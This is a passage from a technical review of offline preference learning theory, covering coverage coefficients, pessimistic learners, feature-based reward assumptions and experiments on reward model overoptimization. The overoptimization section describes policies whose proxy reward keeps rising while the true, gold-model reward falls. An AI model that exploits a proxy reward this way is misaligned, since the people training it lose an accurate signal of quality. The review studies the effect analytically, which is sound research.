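Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove a related bound on how closely a learner can approximate the target policy that maximizes true reward minus a KL penalty. In their hard problems, the target spreads its probability almost evenly over d responses, while the sampling policy nearly always gives the same one. With d = 10, for instance, the sampling policy might give one response 99.2% of the time and each of the others 0.09%.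 About 98% of pairs then compare the common response with itself, and 10,000 pairs include only about 18 comparisons between the common response and any particular rare one.

The coverage coefficient C in this example is about 1,100. Theorem 2.2 of Kim and colleagues bounds the KL divergence between the target and the learned policy from below by a constant times the smaller of C/n and 1/d². Ignoring the constant, the lower bound here stays at 0.01 until the dataset exceeds about 110,000 comparisons, then halves each time the data doubles. Earlier lower bounds, which also apply to online learners, showed only that a learner needs about C samples before its error starts to fall, and did not describe how fast it falls afterwards.

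This result bounds distance from a policy, but two policies can be far apart and still earn nearly the same reward. Kim and colleagues defend the stricter measure because reward alone can hide undesirable behavior, such as collapse onto a few responses. They add that their results convert into regret bounds on the penalized reward. If a different model wrote the responses in the dataset, that model's coverage replaces the starting model's in the theorem.

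### Weak and missing directions in linear rewards

When rewards are a weighted sum of known features, a learner can estimate the reward of a response that no judge saw. The lower bounds for this case therefore depend on which feature differences the comparisons measure.

With a single feature, if the two responses in every comparison differ by 0.1 and the best response has a value of 1, any error in the estimated difference becomes ten times larger when the learner extrapolates to the best response. The best response's feature coverage coefficient is therefore 10, measured from an unseen response of value 0. With many features, the coefficient combines these extrapolation factors across all directions.

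Theorem 3.10 of Zhu and colleagues concerns the class of problems in which this coefficient is at most Λ for the best policy. The problems in the class may differ in their prompts, in the pairs that judges compare and in the true weights. For more than six features, Λ of at least 2 and enough data, there is a set of features for which every learner has a regret of at least

a constant × Λ × √(d / n)

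on some problem in the class, where d is the number of features. Their upper bound for the pessimistic learner has the same form when the range of rewards is fixed. Doubling Λ from 10 to 20 therefore quadruples the data that any method needs for the same guarantee.

Zhu and colleagues assume that the comparisons measure every direction at least slightly, so their theorem applies when coverage is weak but not when it is absent. Chen and Tan address absent coverage in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*. They call a problem consistent if the difference in features between any two responses to the same prompt is a weighted sum of the feature differences between pairs that judges compared. They prove that for every inconsistent problem, there is another with the same prompts, features and comparisons but different true reward weights, such that no algorithm's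 regret goes to zero on both, even with unlimited data.

In the problem that Zhu and colleagues used to show that the greedy learner can fail, only one comparison measured the first feature. Without that comparison, the labels would have the same probabilities whether the weight on the feature was −1 or +1. If the weight is −1, the learner should avoid the two responses that have the feature, but if it is +1, one of them is the best response. Every learner would therefore lose at least 0.5 on average over the two weights, as in the four-response example.

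In the four-response problem, the judges never saw the response that mattered, whereas here they may have seen it thousands of times, but always next to a response with the same value of the first feature. Collecting more samples of a response is not enough if no comparison isolates what makes it good or bad.

### Judges who compare whole sequences

Many tasks take several steps, and a judge often sees only the finished sequence. In such tasks, step coverage is the largest ratio between how often the policy reaches a situation and takes a given action there, and how often the data does. Trajectory coverage is the largest such ratio for trajectories, which are whole sequences of situations and actions.

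Step coverage and trajectory coverage can differ enormously. Suppose a policy always takes a particular action at each of ten steps, and the data contains that action half the time at each step, independently. Step coverage is 2, but trajectory coverage is 2^10, or 1,024. Zhan and colleagues prove in Proposition 2 that trajectory coverage can be C^H when step coverage is C over H steps. The construction in their proof has finite step coverage but infinite trajectory coverage.

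If the data records a reward after every action, step coverage is enough for the usual guarantees in offline reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that it is not enough in general when judges compare whole trajectories. In their main construction, only actions at the last two steps earn rewards, and each of these steps offers two actions, X and Y. One reward function gives 1 for X and 0 for Y at both steps, and the other swaps these rewards. The dataset contains only trajectories with one X and one Y.

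| Last two actions | Share of the data when C = 2 | Total reward if X earns 1 | Total reward if Y earns 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X, X | none | 2 | 0 |
| X, Y | half | 1 | 1 |
| Y, X | half | 1 | 1 |
| Y, Y | none | 0 | 2 |

Each action appears half the time at each step, so step coverage is 2. But every trajectory in the data has a total reward of 1 under both functions, so every comparison is a tie and the labels are coin flips. No number of labels can show whether X or Y is better. Any policy's total rewards under the two functions add up to 2, while the best policy for each function earns 2 under it, so every learner has a regret of 1 averaged over the two functions.

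Something similar could happen with text. If every answer in a dataset has one formal paragraph and one informal paragraph, a judge who likes formality and a judge who dislikes it may both find all the answers equally good. Their labels would not show that one of them would strongly prefer an answer that was formal throughout, but separate scores for each paragraph would.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, identify conditions under which step coverage is enough. A single policy must have generated the data, choosing each action based only on the current situation, and the total reward must be the sum of the step rewards. Their algorithm also needs classes of reward and value functions rich enough to contain the functions it is trying to learn. Its regret then grows with the square root of step coverage, not with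 trajectory coverage.

The result is consistent with the example with X and Y, because that dataset violates the condition on how actions are chosen. Its last action is always the opposite of the one before, even though the situation is the same. A policy that looked only at the situation would choose the two actions independently, and a quarter of its trajectories would end in X, X. Judges would then sometimes compare X, X with Y, Y and prefer the better one 88% of the time.

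This relaxation helps language models little, because the situation a model faces when choosing each token is the entire text so far. At the final token, the probability of reaching the situation and choosing the token is the probability of the whole response, so the largest step ratio equals the largest response ratio. Step coverage is an easier condition only where different histories lead to the same situation, as when two sequences of moves reach the same position in a board game.

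Ren and Xie's Theorem 2 assumes that each trajectory comes with only one noisy score, whose average is the total reward. For long enough trajectories, every learner has a regret of at least a constant times H²/√n on some problem, even when step coverage is at most 2 and the environment is completely predictable. The lower bound on the data needed for a fixed target regret therefore rises by a factor of 16 when the number of steps doubles, compared with a factor of 8 when the data includes a reward at each step. Ren and Xie attribute the difference to compressing H rewards into one number.

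Some tasks are much harder because a single mistake ruins the result. Suppose that a trajectory earns 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. Random attempts almost always fail, and a failure gives almost no clue about which steps went wrong. Theorem 5 of Ren and Xie shows that the data needed for H steps grows as 2^H, even with step coverage of at most 2. By their formula, getting regret below 1/8 takes at least about 262,000 trajectories for 20 steps and about 275 billion for 40. The theorem applies to success labels for single trajectories, not comparisons.

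### The difficulty of one particular problem

In most of these proofs, the hardest problem depends on the dataset size n. The reward gap x in Zhan and colleagues' construction shrinks as the dataset grows, which keeps the two functions hard to tell apart. But a developer faces one problem, whose gaps do not shrink as data is added.

Chen and Tan give bounds for this situation, again with linear rewards. For each inferior response, they take the variance factor of the best estimate of its gap to the best response and divide it by the square of the true gap. They define the problem's hardness as the largest of these ratios.

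If 1% of all comparisons are between two particular responses, and no other comparison gives information about their difference in reward, the variance factor is 100. The hardness is then 100 if the rewards differ by 1, and 10,000 if they differ by 0.1.

For large enough n, their algorithm RL-LOW has an expected regret of at most

exp(−n / (constant × hardness))

This bound falls much faster than 1/√n. They prove a matching lower bound. For each problem in a broad subclass, there is another with the same data collection and at most eight times the hardness, such that any learner's regrets on the two problems sum to at least an expression of the same form with a different constant. Coverage still determines how much data a learner needs, because a pair that judges compare one-tenth as often is ten times as hard. But once the dataset is several times larger than the hardness, the regret is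 nearly zero.

These results are consistent with the slower rate in the worst-case bounds. With a variance factor of 100, the problem whose hardness equals n has a gap of √(100/n). At that dataset size, problems with larger gaps are easy, and mistakes on problems with smaller gaps cause little regret. The worst case always has a gap near √(100/n), and its regret is about as large as that gap.

RL-LOW isn't pessimistic. For each pair of responses, it weights the observed win rates to estimate the difference as precisely as possible, then picks the response with the highest estimated reward. It doesn't need a penalty because Chen and Tan assume that the comparisons inform every difference between responses, and their exponential bound holds only once n is large. By then, no poorly estimated response remains for it to choose by mistake. Their bound for arbitrary n, by contrast, adds up the estimation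 errors of all the inferior responses, so a single rarely compared response can make it large. The bound is therefore small only under a form of all-policy coverage, the condition that pessimism was designed to avoid.

### What the worst case leaves open

These results imply that a learner can't escape the limits of its data, but only when the guarantee must hold in the worst case, the data is fixed, and the class of possible rewards stays the same.

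The theorems prove that for every learner there is some problem on which it does badly. No single problem is hard for every learner, because some learner will guess correctly. In the four-response example, a learner that ignores the data and always gives a1 earns the maximum reward if r1 is true. This is why Chen and Tan's lower bound is on the sum of regrets over two problems.

If r1 and r2 are equally likely, guessing doesn't help, because every learner then averages at most 0.5. If there is a 90% chance that r1 is true, always giving a1 earns 0.9 on average, compared with 0.5 for a0. The worst-case reward for a1 is still 0, so the lower bound still holds, but a developer might reasonably accept that risk.

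Knowledge from outside the preference data can make one reward function more likely than another. A reward model usually starts as a language model that has already learned from a large amount of text. If that background knowledge rules out r2, the class contains only r1, and the learner should choose a1 without seeing any comparisons. This doesn't contradict the lower bounds, which describe what the comparisons can settle when both functions are possible. But if that knowledge is wrong and r2 is true, the realizability assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

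Enlarging the class has the opposite effect. When judges' preferences follow no reward function, for example because they form cycles, a natural goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues prove that covering a single policy is not enough to guarantee this. Intuitively, showing that nothing beats a policy also requires evidence about its rivals. Huang and colleagues' own guarantee needs a condition stronger than single-policy coverage but weaker than all-policy coverage.

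The restriction to fixed data matters just as much. In the four-response problem, 11 comparisons of a1 with a2 would identify the better response about 95% of the time. The reference model would almost never produce those 11 pairs when n is large, but someone who can choose which responses to compare could collect them in minutes.

### Why other rules can be just as good in the worst case

A lower bound applies to every learner, but it does not show that pessimism is the single best strategy. In a dataset without a1 or a2, the pessimistic choice of a0 earns 0.5 under both r1 and r2, but so does a policy that picks a1 and a2 half the time each. Both policies, and any mixture of them, have the smallest possible worst-case regret, 0.5. Always picking a1 has a worst-case regret of 1, which is larger only by a constant factor of the kind minimax theorems typically ignore.

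Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* that optimistic, greedy and pessimistic rules are all minimax optimal for bandits with recorded rewards and a finite number of options. These rules score each option by its estimated reward plus some multiple of its uncertainty, then choose the option with the highest score. The multiple is positive for an optimistic rule, zero for the greedy rule and negative for a pessimistic one.

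This happens because their class of problems fixes how often each option appears in the data but allows any true rewards. It therefore includes problems in which the best option has the fewest observations. These problems are so hard for every rule that they determine the worst case, so the worst case doesn't reflect how rules differ on easier problems.

Adding a third reward function, r3, to the four-response example shows what pessimism offers. r3 assigns 0 to both a1 and a2 and keeps 0.5 for a0, so the best response under r3 is a0, which the data covers well.

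| Policy | Reward under r1 | Reward under r2 | Reward under r3 | Largest regret against the best response | Largest regret against a0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always a0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Even mix of a1 and a2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always a1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Always giving a0 and mixing a1 with a2 have the same worst-case regret against the best response. But the mix can be worth 0.5 less than a0, which the learner knew was worth 0.5 more than the filler. Pessimism is the better rule if a learner should at least match what its data covers, a requirement separate from minimax optimality.

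Xiao and colleagues propose a criterion that weights each problem by how hard it is to estimate the best option's reward from the data. Losing 0.5 under r3, where the best response is common in the data, counts more than losing 0.5 under r1, where the data could not have shown which response was best. They show that pessimistic rules do well under this criterion. They also prove that no rule can be the best on every problem, since any rule that does as well as possible in one environment does far worse than necessary in another.

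Restricting the class of problems has a similar effect to reweighting it. If the class contains only problems where the data covers the best policy, the greedy learner is no longer optimal. Zhu and colleagues' example, in which more data cannot help a greedy learner, belongs to such a class. The case for pessimism is therefore strongest when the reference model gives the best responses reasonably often. If it almost never gives most of them, a pessimistic learner gets the 0.5 and gives up any chance of the 1.

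## Proofs that use features to cover responses nobody sampled

The lower bounds change the reward of a rare or unsampled response without changing the labels, which is possible only if the rewards of different responses can vary independently. When responses share features, as in Zhu and colleagues' four-response problem, their rewards can't vary independently. Proofs based on features use this to cover policies that response coverage excludes, but they hold only if their assumption about how rewards depend on features is correct.

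### Linear rewards and feature differences

Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is linear:

r(x, a) = theta · phi(x, a)

The function phi turns a prompt and a response into a list of d numbers, called features, and theta is a list of d weights. The dot multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. The learner knows phi and has to estimate theta. For a language model, phi is usually the pretrained network without its last layer, so the features are the numbers that layer would have received.

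Under the Bradley-Terry model, the label on a pair of responses a and b depends only on theta · (phi(a) − phi(b)). Each comparison therefore measures the weights in one direction, the difference between the two feature lists. The covariance matrix of feature differences records how strongly the whole dataset measures each direction:

Sigma = average over comparisons of (phi(a) − phi(b))(phi(a) − phi(b))ᵀ

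The feature coverage coefficient of a policy is then

coefficient(pi) = √[(phi(pi) − v)ᵀ Sigma⁻¹ (phi(pi) − v)]

where phi(pi) is the average feature list of the policy's responses and v is a fixed list called the reference vector. Because the formula uses the inverse of Sigma, the coefficient is large when the policy differs from v in a direction that the comparisons measure weakly.

In the pessimistic algorithm, this coefficient is the penalty. The worst-case value of a policy, over all the weights in the confidence set, is

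estimated theta · (phi(pi) − v) − radius × coefficient(pi)

The radius is the same for every policy and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The formula contains no probability ratio, so a response the reference model never gives can still have a small penalty.

The reference vector v is needed because comparisons cannot determine absolute rewards. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two responses to one prompt, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their features differ by (0, 1), so comparing them gives information only about the second reward weight. With v = (0, 0), the coefficient of the first response is infinite because its reward includes the unknown first weight. But that weight contributes equally to both rewards, so it doesn't affect which response is better. Setting v to the second response's features removes it and lowers the coefficient to 1.

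Subtracting the same vector v from every policy's features doesn't change how the policies rank. Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, setting v to the most common feature vector in the data. Zhan and colleagues instead use the average features of the reference distribution.

### An example with three features

Suppose the first feature counts the sources an answer cites, the second counts its worked examples, and the third counts recommendations to switch off security software. For a single prompt, the data contains a plain answer A, an answer B with one source, and an answer C with one worked example. Half the comparisons are between A and B, and the other half are between A and C.

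Half the feature differences are (1, 0, 0) and half are (0, 1, 0), so Sigma is diagonal with entries 1/2, 1/2 and 0. With A as the reference, the coefficient of an answer with features (s, w, 0) is √(2s² + 2w²). The table also gives response coverage and the standard error of each answer's estimated reward relative to A after 1,000 comparisons in which judges split about evenly.

| Answer | Features | Response coverage coefficient | Feature coverage coefficient | Standard error |
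| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1, 0, 0 | 4 | 1.41 | 0.09 |
| C | 0, 1, 0 | 4 | 1.41 | 0.09 |
| D | 1, 1, 0 | infinite | 2 | 0.13 |
| E | 3, 3, 0 | infinite | 6 | 0.38 |
| F | 0, 0, 1 | infinite | infinite | no estimate |

Nobody sampled D, but its reward relative to A is the sum of B's and C's rewards relative to A, both of which the judges measured. The error for D is only about 40% larger than for B. E has three times as much of both features as D, which triples the effect of any error in the weights. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of that factor, so E needs nine times as many as D for the same accuracy.

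A pessimistic learner can choose D. Suppose the estimated weights on the first two features are 1 and 0.5 and the radius is 0.2. The worst-case value is then 1 − 0.28 = 0.72 for B and 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1 for D, so the learner prefers D. If the assumptions hold, this choice is correct, and D is better than every response in the data.

By the same arithmetic, the worst-case value of E is 4.5 − 1.2 = 3.3, because the penalty and the estimated reward both triple from D to E. For an answer with t sources and t worked examples, the worst-case value is 1.1 × t, so the learner will choose the largest t that the policy class allows. Pessimism limits extrapolation in directions that the data measures weakly. Once the data establishes that a direction is good, the linear assumption puts no further limit on how far the learner goes in that direction.

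No comparison measures the third weight, though. Zhu and colleagues handle such cases by adding a small number to the diagonal of Sigma, which makes the coefficient of F finite. With the value they recommend, the regret bound against F is a fixed multiple of the largest weights the class allows, no matter how many comparisons the learner has. A cautious learner will avoid F, since the third weight could be very negative.

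When features carry no information from one response to another, the coverage condition reduces roughly to response coverage. Suppose that each response has its own feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for all others. Every reward function is then linear in the features, and Sigma records only which responses the judges compared with which. Zhu and colleagues point out that the data determines all the reward differences if the comparisons connect every response, directly or through other responses. For example, if judges compared both B and C with A but never compared D with anything, a learner can rank B against C, but D's coefficient is infinite.

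### Coefficients for other reward classes

The coefficient in Zhan and colleagues' regret bound applies to any class of reward functions. For each function in the class, take its error on the difference in reward between two responses. The coefficient is the largest value, over the class, of

(average error between the comparator's responses and the reference's) / √(average squared error on the pairs that judges compared)

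The coefficient can't exceed the square root of trajectory coverage, because an average error is never larger than the square root of the average squared error. If the comparator gives no response more than 200 times as often as the data does, the average squared error on its responses is at most 200 times the average on the data, so the coefficient is at most about 14.1. The argument uses the second response in each pair as the reference, so the reference adds no further mismatch.

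Zhan and colleagues state that the coefficient reaches this limit when the class contains every function. If the same policy samples both responses in each pair, the largest ratio is exactly √((C(pi) − 1)/2), where C(pi) is the response coverage coefficient. For a response that this policy gives one time in 200, the ratio is about 10, so the coefficient matches the limit up to a constant factor. With no restriction on the rewards, the general coefficient therefore measures response coverage.

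For linear rewards, Zhan and colleagues prove that their general coefficient is at most the linear coefficient from Zhu and colleagues, if both use the actual pairs in the dataset. The linear coefficient depends only on features, so a developer can compute it before collecting any labels, while the general one also depends on how each function differs from the true reward, which nobody knows.

Before the idea was used with preferences, *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) defined a coefficient that depends on the function class, for data with recorded rewards. In a one-step problem, it is the largest ratio, over functions in the class, of squared error on the policy's actions to squared error on the data. The coefficient is at most the largest probability ratio between the policy and the data, and it can be much smaller if the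 differences between them have little effect on the errors of functions in the class.

Their regret bound also splits the comparator's behavior into a part that the data covers and a remainder. The remainder's contribution to the bound depends on how much the functions that still fit the data differ there. If they don't differ there, the remainder adds nothing, even if the data contains no examples of that behavior.

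Kim and colleagues instead define their coefficient as the largest ratio, over all directions in feature space, of the target policy's feature variance to the sampling policy's. Suppose the sampling policy gives A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, and the target policy gives A and D half the time each. The sum of the first two features is 0 or 1 in the data, with variance 0.25, and 0 or 2 under the target policy, with variance 1. This direction has the largest ratio, so the coefficient is 4. But the response coverage coefficient is infinite, because the data never contains D.

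A target that always gives D has no spread, so its coefficient under this measure would be 0, compared with 2 under Zhu and colleagues' formula. Kim and colleagues rule out such targets by assuming that the target's features vary by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The KL penalty in their objective normally spreads the target over many responses. Zhu and colleagues' coefficient measures the error in a policy's average reward, while Kim and colleagues' measures how accurately a learner can reproduce the target's whole distribution.

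Kim and colleagues also show why features can matter. For their class of policies, the general bound on the coefficient is e^(2r), where r is the distance between the two policies' weights. At r = 5 the bound is about 22,000, but they note that the true coefficient may grow only as a polynomial in r.

Some coefficients depend on the reward class but still don't extend the guarantee to responses nobody sampled. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies the greedy learner, which only picks responses that some function in the class ranks first, so the data needs to cover only those responses. Suppose the reference model gives four responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.299, 0.2 and 0.001, and no function in the class ranks the last one first. The coefficient is then 1/0.2 = 5 instead of 1/0.001 = 1,000, which cuts the paper's bound on regret by a factor of about 16.

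The coefficient is still one divided by a sampling probability, so it is infinite if any function in the class ranks an unsampled response first. The learner can use the class to determine which responses to ignore, but features don't let it generalize from sampled responses to others.

### Realizability as the price of the extra reach

A feature coverage coefficient depends on both the data and the assumed class. The following table uses the same comparisons as the earlier example and changes only the class.

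| Assumed class of rewards | Coefficient of D | Coefficient of F |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any function of the response | infinite | infinite |
| Weighted sum of the three features | 2 | infinite |
| The same, with weights that add up to zero | 2 | 2 |
| Weighted sum of the first two features only | 2 | 0 |
| Weighted sum of the three features and the product of the first two | infinite | infinite |

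The third row uses a condition that Zhu and colleagues impose to make the solution for the weights unique. If the weights must add up to zero, the third weight equals minus the sum of the first two. The comparisons determine those two, so the learner can use judgements about only sources and worked examples to estimate the effect of recommending that people switch off security software. The condition would be absurd in this example, and the earlier calculations leave it out. But it shows that an assumption can cover a response as effectively as data can, even if the assumption is false.

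In the fourth row, the dangerous case, phi leaves out the third feature, so F has the same features as the plain answer A. The coefficient is therefore 0, and the learner rates the two as equally good with no uncertainty. If the true third weight is −5, F is worse than A by 5.

The same error affects answers that look attractive. Suppose an answer G has one source, one worked example and the harmful recommendation. This learner can't distinguish G from D and gives both a worst-case value of 1.1, so it may pick either, although G's true reward is 1 + 0.5 − 5 = −3.5. The guarantee that a pessimistic learner does at least as well as its reference also fails, because the proof requires the true reward to be in the class.

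Nothing in the data reveals the problem. The fitted weights correctly predict the labels on B against A and C against A, because the harmful feature is absent from all three answers. The learner would also pass a test on new comparisons from the same source. More data narrows its confidence interval for G around the wrong value. If phi included the third feature, the coefficient of G would be infinite, which would reveal the problem.

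A missing feature can be less obvious than this one. An answer with both a source and a worked example may be too long, so that the two together add less value than the sum of what each adds alone. The last row of the table allows for this by adding the product of the two features. The product is 0 for A, B and C and 1 for D, so the data gives no information about its weight, and D is no longer covered. The claim that the data covers D therefore depends on the assumption that the two features don't interact.

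The same can happen when a feature's effect changes with its amount. Suppose t sources are worth 2t − t², and so are t worked examples. One source is then worth 1, and three are worth −3. If the data contains only answers with zero or one of each, a linear model with a weight of 1 on each feature fits it perfectly. That model predicts that E, which has three of each, is worth 6, but E is worth −6.

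Guarantees based on response coverage also depend on realizability, but unlike those based on features, they only need the function class to be accurate on the kind of responses that the data contains, where a developer can test it. If the best function in the class has a root-mean-square error of 0.05 on the data, its average error on a policy with a response coverage coefficient of 4 is at most √4 × 0.05, or 0.1.

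Xie and colleagues use a coefficient that can be much smaller than the probability ratio, but they have to assume more. Their realizability condition requires the class to contain a function that is accurate on the responses of every policy the learner might choose, as well as on the data. They note that accuracy on the data would be enough if the probability ratios were also bounded. Their result that poor coverage does no harm when the remaining functions agree depends on the same condition. The functions in the two-feature class all agree that F equals A, which is wrong.

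Kim and colleagues write that their results extend to a target outside the class if the bound includes an additional error term. The theorem still holds, but nobody can use it as a certificate without knowing the size of the error, which may not be possible to determine from the data.

χPO, the method of Huang and colleagues, takes the opposite side of this trade. Its penalty is the probability ratio itself, so it would never choose D or G if the reference model never gave them. It cannot profit from shared features and cannot be misled by a missing one in such responses. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier theoretical methods have tighter coefficients that reflect the structure of the reward or policy class, and say that these appear to be out of reach for their techniques. They also point out that the feature coverage result of Zhu and colleagues applies only to linear models,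 while they wanted an algorithm for general language models.

### Whether language-model rewards are linear in fixed features

A reward model typically ends in a linear layer, so its score is a weighted sum of that layer's inputs. This is true even of a poor model, so it is not evidence that the true reward is linear in those inputs.

The theorem assumes that the feature map phi is fixed, so it doesn't cover a developer who trains the whole network. Zhu and colleagues say that reward learning in InstructGPT can also change phi, and that they hold it fixed to simplify the analysis. Training the whole network searches a much larger class of reward functions, which is more likely to contain the true reward. But a larger class also contains more functions that fit the comparisons and disagree about other responses, so the coefficient of an unsampled response can be far larger than the fixed-feature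 formula suggests.

Comparisons relax the condition in one respect. Lee and colleagues split the reward into a part that depends on the response and a part that depends only on the prompt. The second part cancels when a judge compares two responses to the same prompt, so only the first has to lie in the class. They call this weaker condition weak realizability.

They also tested linear scorers on the internal states of a frozen language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They collected 1,000 of the model's responses to each of 1,000 prompts and represented each response by the average of its final-layer states, a vector of 3,072 numbers. They trained one scorer to predict the absolute scores given by an existing reward model, and another to predict differences between scores for the same prompt. They trained both on 800 prompts and used them to pick responses for the other 200.

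The researchers repeated this with scores from three reward models. With at least 64 scored responses per prompt, the scorer trained on differences had lower regret for all three. With 512, its regret was lower by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. According to their theory, training on differences has the advantage when the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt is not linear in the features. The results therefore suggest that the full scores are not linear in these features. Feature coverage requires the response-dependent part to be linear, and the results don't show whether it is.

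The experiment also shows roughly how much data a fixed feature list would need. With two scored responses per prompt, 800 prompts provide 800 feature differences, which can measure at most 800 of the 3,072 directions, leaving at least 2,272 unmeasured. A policy that differs from the reference in any unmeasured direction has an infinite coefficient unless the learner makes a further assumption, such as that the weights are small. With 512 responses per prompt, there are more than enough differences to measure every direction, but only if the responses vary in all of them.

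All the test responses came from the same model as the training responses, so good performance on them is evidence that a linear scorer works for new prompts with familiar kinds of response. The guarantee for an answer like D needs the scorer to work for combinations that the model never produced. Testing that would require leaving some kinds of response out of the training data and checking the scorer's predictions on them. Experiments on transfer from easy to hard problems come closer to such a test.

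Lee and colleagues leave it to future work to determine whether weak realizability holds for language models and to find weaker conditions that would still support useful guarantees.

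## Language-model experiments with a known reward

To tell whether a policy gets worse as it moves away from the preference data, researchers need to know the true reward of responses that judges rarely or never compared. Human judges would have to label new responses at every stage of training, and detecting small differences in quality takes many labels. Researchers therefore often replace the human judges with a large reward model, called the gold model, and treat its scores as the true reward. The gold model labels pairs of responses, a smaller reward model (the proxy) learns from those labels, and a policy then trains to score well with the proxy. Researchers can easily score any response with the gold model, so they can track the true reward as the proxy's score rises.

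### Quality rises, peaks and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model that OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT. Their proxy reward models ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. As in the standard theoretical set-up, the responses came from the starting policy, usually a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model trained on human demonstrations. The label always favored the response with the higher gold score, so there was no label noise. The dataset had 100,000 comparisons, with 10,000 held out for testing.

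They optimized against the proxy with reinforcement learning and with best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the starting policy and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. If no two responses tie, the KL divergence between best-of-N and the starting policy is log N − (N − 1)/N regardless of the proxy, and the coverage coefficient C is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2.

| N | KL divergence | Coverage coefficient |
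| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 500 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 30,000 |

The experiments went up to N = 60,000. With 90,000 training comparisons, the simplified penalty √(C/n) from the pessimism proofs is 0.07 at N = 1,000 and 0.58 at N = 60,000, so the theorems guarantee little at the largest N tested.

In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted

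best-of-N: gain in gold score = a × d − b × d²

reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = a × d − b × d × log d

where a and b are constants that differ between the methods. By the best-of-N formula, the policy is back at its starting quality at four times the KL divergence of the peak. By the formula for reinforcement learning, it takes about 7.4 times. They chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

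Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can't by itself explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score is the gold score plus such noise, and the two have equal variances, selecting for the proxy raises the gold score half as fast as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the data, the proxy may learn that longer is better without limit. The bandit example with one rarely observed option suggests another cause, since selecting for the proxy can also lower the gold score when the noise is larger for rare responses.

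The KL penalty did not help, because it had the same effect as stopping training earlier. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty's strength. This fits Huang and colleagues' argument that a KL penalty is too weak to count as pessimism, although Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings. Larger proxies and more data did help. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons changed nothing, whereas using four times as many comparisons made a large difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

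The gold model may give high rewards to answers that only look right, and these would count as good in the experiment. Gao and colleagues name this gap between the labels and what people want as their main limitation.

Gao and colleagues fixed one gold model in advance instead of picking the hardest reward that fits the labels, so their experiments don't test the worst case in the lower bounds. The gold model also has the same architecture as the proxies. They warn that reward models may be substantially correlated, which could stop the results from carrying over to human judges. If the gold model and the proxy extrapolate in similar ways, quality will fall later in optimization than it would with a human judge in the gold model's place.

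### How the peak depends on the amount of data

The 2022 experiments gave no clean rule for how the peak moves as the number of comparisons grows. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The resulting datasets ranged from 600 comparisons, drawn from two prompts, to 300,000. The researchers tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses to choose from, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached at any N.

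That peak grew in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, plus a constant. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80.3% for a square root and 57.1% for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, too close to tell which of the two is right from the smallest proxy alone. For the larger proxies, the square root of the logarithm fit better than the plain logarithm when the labels had no noise. Drawing the labels from the Bradley-Terry model flipped about a third of them but didn't change the shape of the curve.

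The theory explains why growth is so slow. It assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. Comparisons therefore carry no information about a response that appears in none of them, and its expected reward is the average. With n comparisons, a learner can know something about at most 2n responses, so it can do no better than return the best of those that suit the prompt. The best of 1,000 normal draws lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9, so a thousand times as many comparisons gives only about 50% more improvement.

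The lower bound from the pessimism proofs, reward minus √(C/n), has the same shape. If the comparator policy returns whichever of N reference-model responses has the highest true reward, and rewards are normally distributed, its gain grows roughly as √(2 log N) and its penalty is about √(N/(2n)). The bound is highest when N grows almost in proportion to n, and it then rises as √(2 log n). The match is heuristic because the theorems assume bounded rewards.

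Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ignoring constants, their bounds show only that the right N lies between the square root of the number of comparisons and the number itself.

The experiment is stronger evidence for the shape of the curve than for the independence assumption. All the test prompts were new, so the proxies had seen none of the responses they ranked, and every gain came from generalizing across prompts. The theory represents that generalization with a single number, the fraction of responses that suit a given prompt. The peaks are also a best case, because the researchers picked N using the gold scores, while a developer with human labels would have to guess which N to use.

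### Reward models that make the same mistakes

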